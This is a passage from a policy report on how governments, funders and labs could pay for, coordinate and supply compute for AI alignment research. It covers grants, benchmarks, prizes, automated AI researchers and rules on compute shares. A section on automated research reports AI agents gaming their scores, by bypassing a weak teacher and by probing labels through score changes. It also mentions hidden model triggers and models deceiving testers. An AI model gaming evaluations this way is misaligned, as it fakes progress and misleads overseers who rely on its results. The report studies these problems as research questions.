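Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint work on evaluations. Rivals would reveal much less by testing whether models make false or biased statements than by testing whether they can attack a power grid. A lab can also warn others that a model is dangerous without explaining how it got the model to behave dangerously. This helps explain why Song and colleagues could include some tests for dangerous abilities among their areas of mutual interest.

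But the two papers are not independent evidence. Song and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann co-wrote both. Bucknall and colleagues also reason from examples, without measuring how often joint research has leaked secrets or weighing the benefits of cooperating in each area against the risks.

The topics that are safest for rivals to share would do little for alignment directly. Governments would need to check each other's compute mainly to enforce limits on AI, so the research that rivals can most easily share may do more to help restrict AI than to steer it. The paper does not assess alignment methods as a separate area, but it notes that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common alignment method, can also improve its performance. Research on such training might fail the test, while a mathematical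 study of why the training goes wrong might pass.

Governments could avoid most of these risks by agreeing only on which problems to study. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, where countries pursue the same goal separately, as opposed to collaboration, where they work on it together. The United States and China could each pay their own scientists to study how to detect deceptive models, then publish whatever they considered safe to share. Neither would need access to the other's models or chips. They might duplicate some work, and one might spend less than it promised, but that would be much less dangerous than having a model stolen.

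### Who could look after an agenda?

Several international bodies could maintain a shared agenda, but none has much money for it. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews what scientists know about AI's abilities and risks. Funders can use it to see where the evidence is weak, but it does not fund studies or recommend policies. Song and colleagues count 33 governments behind the 2025 edition, including those of the United States and China. China and 28 other countries backed the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to.

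The network of national AI safety institutes has come closer to coordinating research funding. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. At the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and other funders promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fake images. South Korea promised $7.2 million of this over four years. The United States planned to contribute through USAID, which it dismantled in 2025.

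Each funder kept control of its own contribution, so the pledge resembled a set of earmarked CGIAR projects more than a common fund. The subject was also not closely related to alignment, since a tool that detects fake images can protect people from fraud but does not make an AI system follow its developers' intentions.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American government had already removed from its own institute's name. The name describes the members' joint work fairly well. In an early exercise, they tested models using software that Britain and Singapore had developed.

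The network has kept this narrower role. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), leaders meeting in Paris in November 2026 recognised that the network could help make tests and their results easier to compare and more widely available. Comparable tests would help alignment researchers find out whether their methods work. But the leaders did not ask the network to choose or fund alignment projects.

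The United Nations has wider membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 experts, no more than two from any country, summarise existing research in a yearly report. The assembly planned the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can fund research or require governments to do so.

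The panel could still report which research priorities nobody was funding, as WHO's observatory does for neglected diseases. The panel's influence on American funders may be limited, because the United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The Security Council has also discussed AI, most recently on 23 September 2026, but its job is to keep the peace, not to plan research.

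### What governments say they want

The American government supports some safety research but opposes global control of AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal investment in making AI easier to understand and control. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This position does not rule out a voluntary research agenda, which would require neither.

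Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. The Paris Peace Forum reports that an American executive order in June 2026 created a classified process for testing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. The government will share the findings only as it thinks appropriate. Bucknall and colleagues found this kind of research the hardest for rivals to share.

China has been more enthusiastic about international institutions. Its plan for global AI governance, also from July 2025, supported a leading role for the UN and called for more cooperation on AI safety, but set aside no money for joint alignment research. China has also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. American officials have reason to suspect that China wants influence as well as safety, and the American plan included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

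The European Union has relied more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks, which should increase demand for better tests. The European Commission also belongs to the institute network, and a member of its AI Office contributed to each edition of the Singapore agenda. European governments have resisted binding research budgets before, when they helped block the health research treaty that WHO's experts proposed in 2012.

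Countries without frontier labs probably have the most to gain from shared research. The Paris Peace Forum argues that AI from abroad threatens their infrastructure, and that they depend on its developers' goodwill to understand the threat. In IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the notice for the second meeting, Singapore's government argues that countries need to cooperate to make the best use of limited resources. The same argument persuaded CGIAR's donors to share the cost of crop research, although those donors were mostly rich countries helping poorer ones.

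In the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, nine countries and nine companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments. Government.nl lists the countries as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The agreement could supply some of the shared infrastructure that researchers want, but it includes no research budget and no deadline.

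Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, although these were the Singapore scientists' first example of what rivals might want to agree on.

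An alignment research agenda may be useful even if the two rivals don't both sign it. CGIAR began with a small group of donors, and farmers planted its seeds even in countries that had given nothing. Middle powers could likewise fund and publish alignment research that American and Chinese labs could use. But while CGIAR's scientists could study the seeds in their own centres' collections, researchers funded by middle powers would need American and Chinese companies to let them study the most capable models.

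## Would more money produce more alignment research?

More money would produce more alignment research, but less than the size of the grants suggests. Some of the money would pay for work that researchers or labs would have done anyway, and some would go to capability research labeled as safety. The supply of trained people also set a firm limit until recently, but AI systems that do research are starting to loosen it.

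### From a grant to new research

If G is the money a fund gives out and N is the value of the alignment research that exists only because of it, then

additionality = N / G.

Suppose an international fund gives out $100 million in a year. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Change | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for alignment research | | $100 million |
| Capability projects with a safety label | −$15 million | $85 million |
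| Projects that teams would have done with other money | −$25 million | $60 million |
| Work lost because funded teams hired from other alignment groups | −$20 million | $40 million |
| Cuts that labs make to their own alignment research | −$10 million | $30 million |

Additionality is 30 percent, so each dollar of new research costs the fund $3.33. That could still be a good price if the research is valuable enough. The amount of new research also depends on what other funders do with the $25 million they no longer need to spend on the same teams. If they put $15 million of it into other alignment projects, total new research rises to $45 million.

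Evidence from medicine suggests that losses like these can be large. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. They reported in 2011 that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. They explained that scientists who were turned down often found money elsewhere. Alignment researchers have fewer funders to turn to, so grants to them may add more.

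Companies can replace their own spending with public money. The economist Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that small American firms with federal research grants cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar they received. But in a review published the same year, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole found such substitution in only about a third of the studies they examined. An alignment fund that paid universities would affect labs less directly. A lab might drop a project because outsiders were doing it, or spend more because its staff had to adapt the outsiders' methods to its own models. Paying labs directly would be riskier, because a lab could use the money it saved to race its rivals.

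An international fund could partly measure for itself whether grants produce research that would not otherwise happen. For example, someone could follow the 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund, and count how many teams had done the work anyway after two years. The funded proposals were probably better on average, so the fairest comparison would be between funded and unfunded proposals that the panel scored almost equally.

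### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

A fund that wanted to avoid hiring from existing alignment groups would have to attract scientists from other subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much this costs in medicine, using data on targeted NIH grants. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside money for a narrow one, such as brain tumours in children.

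Each of these competitions offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the topic, then looked at who applied. Applications from scientists who had worked on something else indicate how much money makes up for the trouble of changing subject. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of the study, estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 percent. Changes of that size are common in the data, but none of the NIH's usual grants pays that much.

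Scientists' closeness to a topic affected their decision to apply far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile.

To check whether the winners did what the NIH wanted, Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic, so the grants redirected research. Both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because Myers found that the scientists who pursue them may be more productive.

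By this measure, the Alignment Project's grants, which the AI Security Institute capped at £1 million, look too small to persuade many researchers to change subject much. Yet hundreds of teams applied, probably in part because the agenda's discipline-specific questions were close to their existing work. Changing subject is also probably cheaper for theorists than for biologists, because theorists have no laboratory to re-equip. A steering body might therefore achieve more by finding alignment problems close to what scientists already do than by offering larger grants. To keep them working on alignment, it would probably have to continue funding them after the first grant ended.

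### When capability research carries a safety label

A fund that pays well for safety research gives capability researchers a reason to describe their work as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety progress. It lists grant applications among the causes, along with companies' public relations and the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. The paper examines whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models on safety, measure anything except general ability. It does not count mislabelled grants.

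They began with 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. If B is the table of scaled scores, with one row for each model, and w is the list of weights, then

capability score of model i = (B · w)ᵢ.

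This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the 26 chat models they analysed. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the models are in the same order in both rankings, zero means the rankings are unrelated, and −100 percent means the order is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

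| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

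For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 68 percent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

A high correlation can mean that a benchmark is a capability test with a misleading name, or that the property itself improves as models become more capable, in which case labs will probably deliver it without a grant. Either way, paying researchers to raise the score would add little. Money is more likely to help where the correlation is negative, as with sycophancy, because ordinary progress was making the problem worse.

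Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research, but their data do not show this. Their two alignment benchmarks measured which answers people like. Neither tested whether a model hides its goals, which is one of alignment theorists' main worries.

AI models have changed a great deal since 2024, but the problems with the tests remain. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests with the same safety label often ranked the models differently. Some correlations between bias tests, and some between tests of refusing harmful requests, were close to zero or negative. In one popular bias test, models read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must then answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model may choose John because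 of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues caution that some disagreement between benchmarks may be legitimate, since bias and safety each cover several things. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), however, tested 37 alignment behaviours in a single framework and found that they shared a general factor, so models that did well on some tended to do well on others. The common framework may explain part of this, because Desai and colleagues found that using an AI judge made benchmarks agree more than sharing a label did. *Pressure Reveals Character* also cites a test called MASK, on which honesty did not track general capability. A funder can therefore find tests that separate safety from capability, but it has to check each one.

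### Why labs like safety research that spills over

Even perfect tests would not divide all research neatly into safety and capability, because some methods improve both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of this capability spillover. People choose the better answer from each pair a model gives. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

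Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, introduced the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT.

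One can conclude that safety researchers sped up the race. One can also argue that labs adopted the method because customers liked the results, and that a safety method no lab uses protects nobody. Both may be true. In Andrew Leigh's formula for the probability of extinction, P, a project that adds a little capability, ΔA, and a little defence, ΔD, lowers the risk if

(∂P/∂A) × ΔA + (∂P/∂D) × ΔD < 0.

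Some spillover is therefore acceptable if the gain in defence is large enough. Nobody can measure these slopes, so a funding committee would have to rely on judgement. Spillover also makes rules harder to set in advance. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing a safety share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

Spillover also affects whether a grant adds research that would not have happened anyway. Labs have their own reasons to pay for methods that improve their products, so grants for those methods may add nothing. Methods that make a product slower or less helpful do need grants, but labs may not use them. The most promising targets are methods that are expensive to discover but easy to adopt, such as training that makes a model more honest without making it worse at anything else.

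### What would a prize pay for?

A funder that pays only for results doesn't need to trust an applicant's label, but it has to describe the result in advance, as Gavi could for a vaccine. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and a solution is easy to verify. Delaney's best candidates are therefore in hardware. For example, a funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre's chips run models but not train them. Some research on the inner workings of models also qualifies. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find a hidden trigger planted in a model.

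Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in that much detail. The Alignment Project asks how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. This is a good research question, but it would work poorly as the terms of a contract because it includes no way to tell when someone has succeeded.

A payable result would need a named failure, an agreed way to measure it and test questions that the competitors have never seen. It would also need a check that the winning model was still useful, since a model that refuses every request never helps a criminal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come close to this for ten familiar failures, including deception and sycophancy. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and scored a training method by how much of the possible improvement it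 achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. They combined results across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than a simple average would. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another gets √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They then tested the best methods on a hidden benchmark and on larger models, and the improvements persisted.

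A funder could offer a prize on these terms now. It would be buying progress on failures that researchers already know how to measure, and it would inherit any flaws in the benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a striking one in R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Under the benchmark's scoring formula, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

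2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Which model wins could also depend on the test. Among the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B did best at not completing harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records.

A better formula would fix R-Judge's scoring, but other problems are more fundamental. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes such scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because an artificial scenario stands in for safety and a number stands in for what the model did. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers cannot measure safety directly, because nobody can safely put a very capable AI where it could cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does.

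Expert judges could replace the test. Delaney considers a prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, for anyone who convinces a varied panel that they have solved alignment, but thinks many small advances are more likely than one final solution. A large prize would also discourage teams from sharing early results, and some teams could not afford to work for years before being paid. Grants for better tests look more useful at this stage. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a Schmidt Sciences call for research that includes evaluations with more predictive power. If that work succeeds, prizes for alignment will become more practical.

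### When AI systems do the research

In 2026, AI agents began to do some alignment research better and far more cheaply than people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, a problem that resembles humans supervising a more capable AI. Scores ran from zero, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to one, if it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

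AI agents also developed the methods that Chen and colleagues tested on the ten failures. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour to propose ideas for seven of the failures, while the agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips they used for training. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because they tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results, while the humans could not revise their ideas after a test. But the price difference matters more to a funder. The Alignment Project's average award, about $600,000, would buy 4,000 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or about 27,000 hours of an agent's at $22.

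A public fund that bought those hours might still add little. The agents did well on problems with a clear score, and labs have good reasons to fix many of those problems themselves. Chen and colleagues have already tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's own models, and the resulting model scored close to the released version on the ten failures.

Some of the agents' discoveries also failed to carry over to new settings. The best method in Wen and colleagues' experiment scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Another top method brought no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system.

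The agents also cheated. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating. That figure includes only the cheating their monitors caught.

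Money can now buy many more experiments, so the shortage is increasingly of people who can design good tests and check the results. Wen and colleagues still find it much quicker to understand and verify the AI agents' solutions than to invent their own, but Bowkis and colleagues expect checking to become harder. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate teams.

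The two groups are mostly describing different work. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a problem with a single measurable score, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about judgements such as whether the combined evidence shows that a new model is safe to release. An international body could leave much of the measurable work to the labs and pay independent experts for work that depends on such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues compare the future role of human researchers to that of a funding body assessing the work it has paid for. They also list choosing between research directions among the tasks that people do unreliably, so cheaper research would not make steering it any easier.

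Compute may become the other limit. Chen and colleagues allowed each method about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, which a university could afford many times over. Studying failures that appear only in the most capable models would take far more compute.

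## Could computing power be directed toward alignment work?

An international body could give computing power to alignment researchers outside the frontier labs, but even a very large recent donation is tiny compared with what one lab uses. Requiring labs to use a share of their own compute for safety work would provide far more, and the work would be done where the most capable models are. But only governments could impose such a rule, and nobody has yet shown that auditors could enforce it against a lab determined to cheat.

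| Route | Who controls the compute | What researchers can study | How someone could check its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated cloud credits | The donor sets the amount and terms; a fund or university usually picks the projects | Any model they can download, including its internals | The cloud company's usage records and the researchers' reports |
| Time on public supercomputers | A public agency, advised by scientific reviewers | The same downloadable models | The operator's records and the researchers' reports |
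| A required share of labs' compute | A government sets the share; the lab picks the projects | The lab's newest models and their internals, but mainly for its own staff | Auditors inside the lab, detailed logs and published results |

### What the donations buy

The UK government said that Amazon's computing credits for the Alignment Project, worth up to £5 million, would allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach". The full £5 million, divided equally, would give each of the fund's 60 projects about £83,000. At an illustrative price of $2 per hour for an advanced chip, that would keep six chips running for a year. A team could use them to test many training methods on small models, but not to train a large one.

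Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, promised much more on 14 October 2026. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), British researchers will get compute worth $50 million a year for five years, through British cloud companies. The recipients include Imperial College London and projects led by Oxford and University College London. Much of the work will be on the safety of AI agents. At $2 per chip per hour, $50 million a year would keep about 2,850 chips running continuously.

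These sums are small for a frontier lab. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Gan, who takes the figures from Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering. At that rate, about $22 billion a year, Nvidia's yearly contribution would cover this spending for about 20 hours, and Amazon's credits would cover it for less than three.

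The donations can still pay for much research that doesn't need a frontier model. At the same illustrative price, each half-hour test in the automated experiments on ten alignment failures would cost about $1 in compute, so a few thousand dollars in credits would pay for thousands of tests.

A company that donates compute also helps decide how it is used. Nvidia chose the country and the broad subject, although Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) noted that the company had not yet detailed how it would divide the compute among the laboratories. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the pledge as capacity rather than grants, so the universities will need other money for salaries. Nvidia also makes its money from companies that buy chips to build more capable AI, so while it may be glad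 to support tests of AI agents, it has little reason to support devices that would stop its chips from training models.

An international body with money could rent computing power instead of relying on donations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. Some of the rest is available to rent. The top labs may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, a body that had signed long contracts early would be better placed than one that had to bid against them.

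### Time on public supercomputers

Governments already award computing time by competition. Scientists apply for time on a public supercomputer, other scientists review the applications, and the operator runs the winners' jobs. The US Department of Energy has long awarded time on its largest machines this way, mostly for subjects such as physics and climate. Through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European Union and participating countries buy machines together, and researchers compete across borders for time on them.

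This route gives a public body more control than a donation does, because no company can change the terms. The body can also reserve computing time for a research theme. When the US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in 2024, its first call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

Public supercomputers are small by the labs' standards, and alignment researchers have to share them with others, such as biologists and climate scientists. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the most powerful in Britain, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about twice as many as could be rented with Nvidia's pledge at $2 an hour each. Reviewers from established subjects may also prefer proposals that resemble work they know, so a body that wanted alignment projects would probably need a separate panel to review them.

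Checking usage is fairly easy, because the operator knows who ran each job and for how long. These records cannot show whether the results helped safety more than capability, but reviewers can judge the plan beforehand and the published results afterwards. Mistakes also matter less than they would at a frontier lab, because misusing a few hundred chips at a university would hardly change the pace of frontier AI.

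### Looking inside a model

Neither route gives researchers the models they most need to study. Frontier labs sell access to many of their models, but customers can normally only send questions and receive answers, not examine a model's internals. These internals are the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the numbers it computes while producing each answer.

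Suppose the travel agency's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a booking is refundable. Anyone who sees its answers can count how often this happens. With access to the model's internals, they can look for signs that it had the correct rule available and gave a different answer, which would suggest deception rather than ignorance. They can also change some of the internal numbers and see whether the behaviour changes.

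With donated credits or supercomputer time, researchers can look inside models that anyone may download. Several Chinese companies publish such models, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. Within a year, outsiders may therefore be able to look inside a model roughly as capable as today's best American ones. That would be enough to study problems that all large models share, but not to find out whether one lab's training had taught its newest model to deceive testers, since a different company's model might not have that flaw.

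Labs have good reason to keep their model weights in-house, because a stolen copy would give a rival most of what they spent billions to develop. AI Futures Project writes that American companies' security is still far from being able to withstand a determined government. An international centre that held copies would give thieves another target. It would probably be safer for researchers to work with the models on machines that the lab controls.

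A few outsiders already work this way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had access much like an employee's to some of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor a set of measurements. A scientist with an unrelated question about the model's internals would need a different arrangement, and Anthropic could end either arrangement.

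### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. That is far more compute than any outside donor has promised for alignment. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike would do the work.

OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute covered only the compute it had secured by mid-2023. If its supply doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25 percent of the supply four years later. In the announcement, OpenAI also gave no yearly schedule and named nobody outside the company to check that it kept the promise.

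Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to 20 percent.

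These accounts come mostly from people who were unhappy with OpenAI, and the company may have counted safety work elsewhere toward the total. But nobody outside the company could determine whether it had kept its pledge, because OpenAI had not said what would count. An international body that accepted a similar pledge would need a stated number of chip-hours for each year and the right to inspect the records.

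### Requiring a share of labs' compute

AI Futures Project wants the US government to make such commitments compulsory. In August 2026 it suggested that frontier labs might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. A lab that spends $22 billion a year on compute would then have to spend $5.5 billion of it on safety research, 110 times Nvidia's yearly contribution. The project's staff wrote the proposals in less than a week and call them tentative.

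Anthropic has published the clearest evidence of how much compute a lab gives safety work when no rule requires it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took an estimated 6 percent of the company's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. If research took half of Anthropic's total compute, safety would account for 3 percent of the total, worth about $670 million a year. That would still be 13 times what Nvidia is giving British researchers.

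The 6 percent figure relies on staff labelling their own work as best they could, as Gan points out. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound, since a mathematician who proves something useful about deceptive models may need almost no chips. A lab told to raise its safety share several times over might therefore fill part of it with experiments that taught little.

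Auditors would have to decide what counts as safety research. AI Futures Project tries to avoid that decision by making labs publish everything they do with the safety compute, including most of the code. A lab that used this compute to find a more efficient way to train models would have to share the discovery with its rivals.

This weakens the incentive to cheat but may not remove it. The lab has to spend the compute on something publishable, but if it sees little use for more safety research, it might still prefer a discovery that cuts costs for every lab, including itself. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a requirement of about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if labs spent all of it on capability, and raise it once the rules seemed to work. The need to publish might also lead labs to keep their best models and methods out of the experiments for fear of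 leaks, which would lose the main advantage of doing safety research inside a lab.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead that each company log everything it runs on its chips, classify the work and publish the totals. A log entry might record the user, the kind of work, the model, the data, the type of chip and the number of hours. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour.

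Dean and Larsen argue that companies that tried hard could evade the basic version. They think additional measures would let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of a lab's total compute, a lab could fake all of a 5 percent safety requirement, though not most of a 25 percent one. They propose separating capability research from everything else, which is somewhat different from deciding whether an experiment improves safety. Dean also contributed to the AI Futures Project proposal, so their optimism is not independent support for it.

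The United States has no such rule. Gan describes a White House accord of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors. The accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

Extending the rule to other countries would be harder. AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find it difficult to agree on auditors, and both might demand closer access than a domestic regulator would need. They would also worry about chips hidden outside the agreement. Software that stops an American company from cheating might not stop a government with physical access to the data centre, so inspectors might need hardware that monitors the traffic between chips. A body that relied only on agendas and grants could not do this enforcement.

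An international body would be better suited to the part of AI Futures Project's proposal that lets labs meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. An international fund could collect those donations and award them by peer review. It would have far more compute than credits have provided so far, although its researchers would still need permission to study the labs' models.

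### When cheaper compute makes a race more dangerous

A government might hope that cheaper compute would let labs afford more safety research without forcing them to do anything. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a model of a race to show when this could backfire. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Performance, p, and safety, s, follow

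p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ),

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute spent on each, and A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The last exponent, θ, shows how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a lab with twice its only rival's performance has a two-thirds chance of winning. A developer's safety, s, is the odds against it causing a disaster, so if s is 9, its chance of avoiding one is 9/10. If any developer causes a disaster, every developer suffers a loss. Otherwise, the winner collects a prize.

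When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes everyone safer only if

θ > α / β.

Suppose α and β are both one half, so the threshold for θ is 1, and cheap compute leads a lab to double its spending on both safety and performance. The doubling multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 2, the odds fall by 29 percent, and a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster drops to about 86 percent. If θ is one half, the odds rise by 19 percent, and the same 90 percent chance rises to about 91 percent. Cheaper compute is dangerous when the added capability makes a system so much harder to control that the extra safety research can't compensate.

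Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. It may be low for chatbots that give travel advice, since customers want them to be reliable as well as capable. It could be much higher for systems that can deceive the people who test them. Making compute cheaper for everyone could therefore reduce the risk from travel chatbots while increasing the risk from systems capable of deception.

The results change if only one developer gets the discount. With a large enough subsidy, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent, because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to hurry and can spend its cheap compute on safety. If a government spread the same money among all the developers, they would stay level and keep racing.

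A modest subsidy can reduce safety by giving one lab a small lead, which tempts the other to cut corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find that when safety becomes fairly costly as performance rises, subsidising the more productive lab tends to be better than subsidising the weaker one. In one of their examples, though, subsidising neither is best once that cost is high enough.

Giving cheap compute to the more careful lab is not reliably better either, since a reckless rival may take more risks to keep up. If the reckless lab gets the compute instead, it feels less pressure, and the careful lab may refuse to lower its standards. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the careful lab is clearly better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, but real labs probably differ less starkly than that.

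The model leaves out reasons to rush other than the fixed prize for winning. A developer that wants advanced AI soon for its own sake, or whose profits grow with performance, might spend a huge subsidy on going faster. Jensen and colleagues also found their results by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so the results are regular patterns that have not been proven to hold in general.

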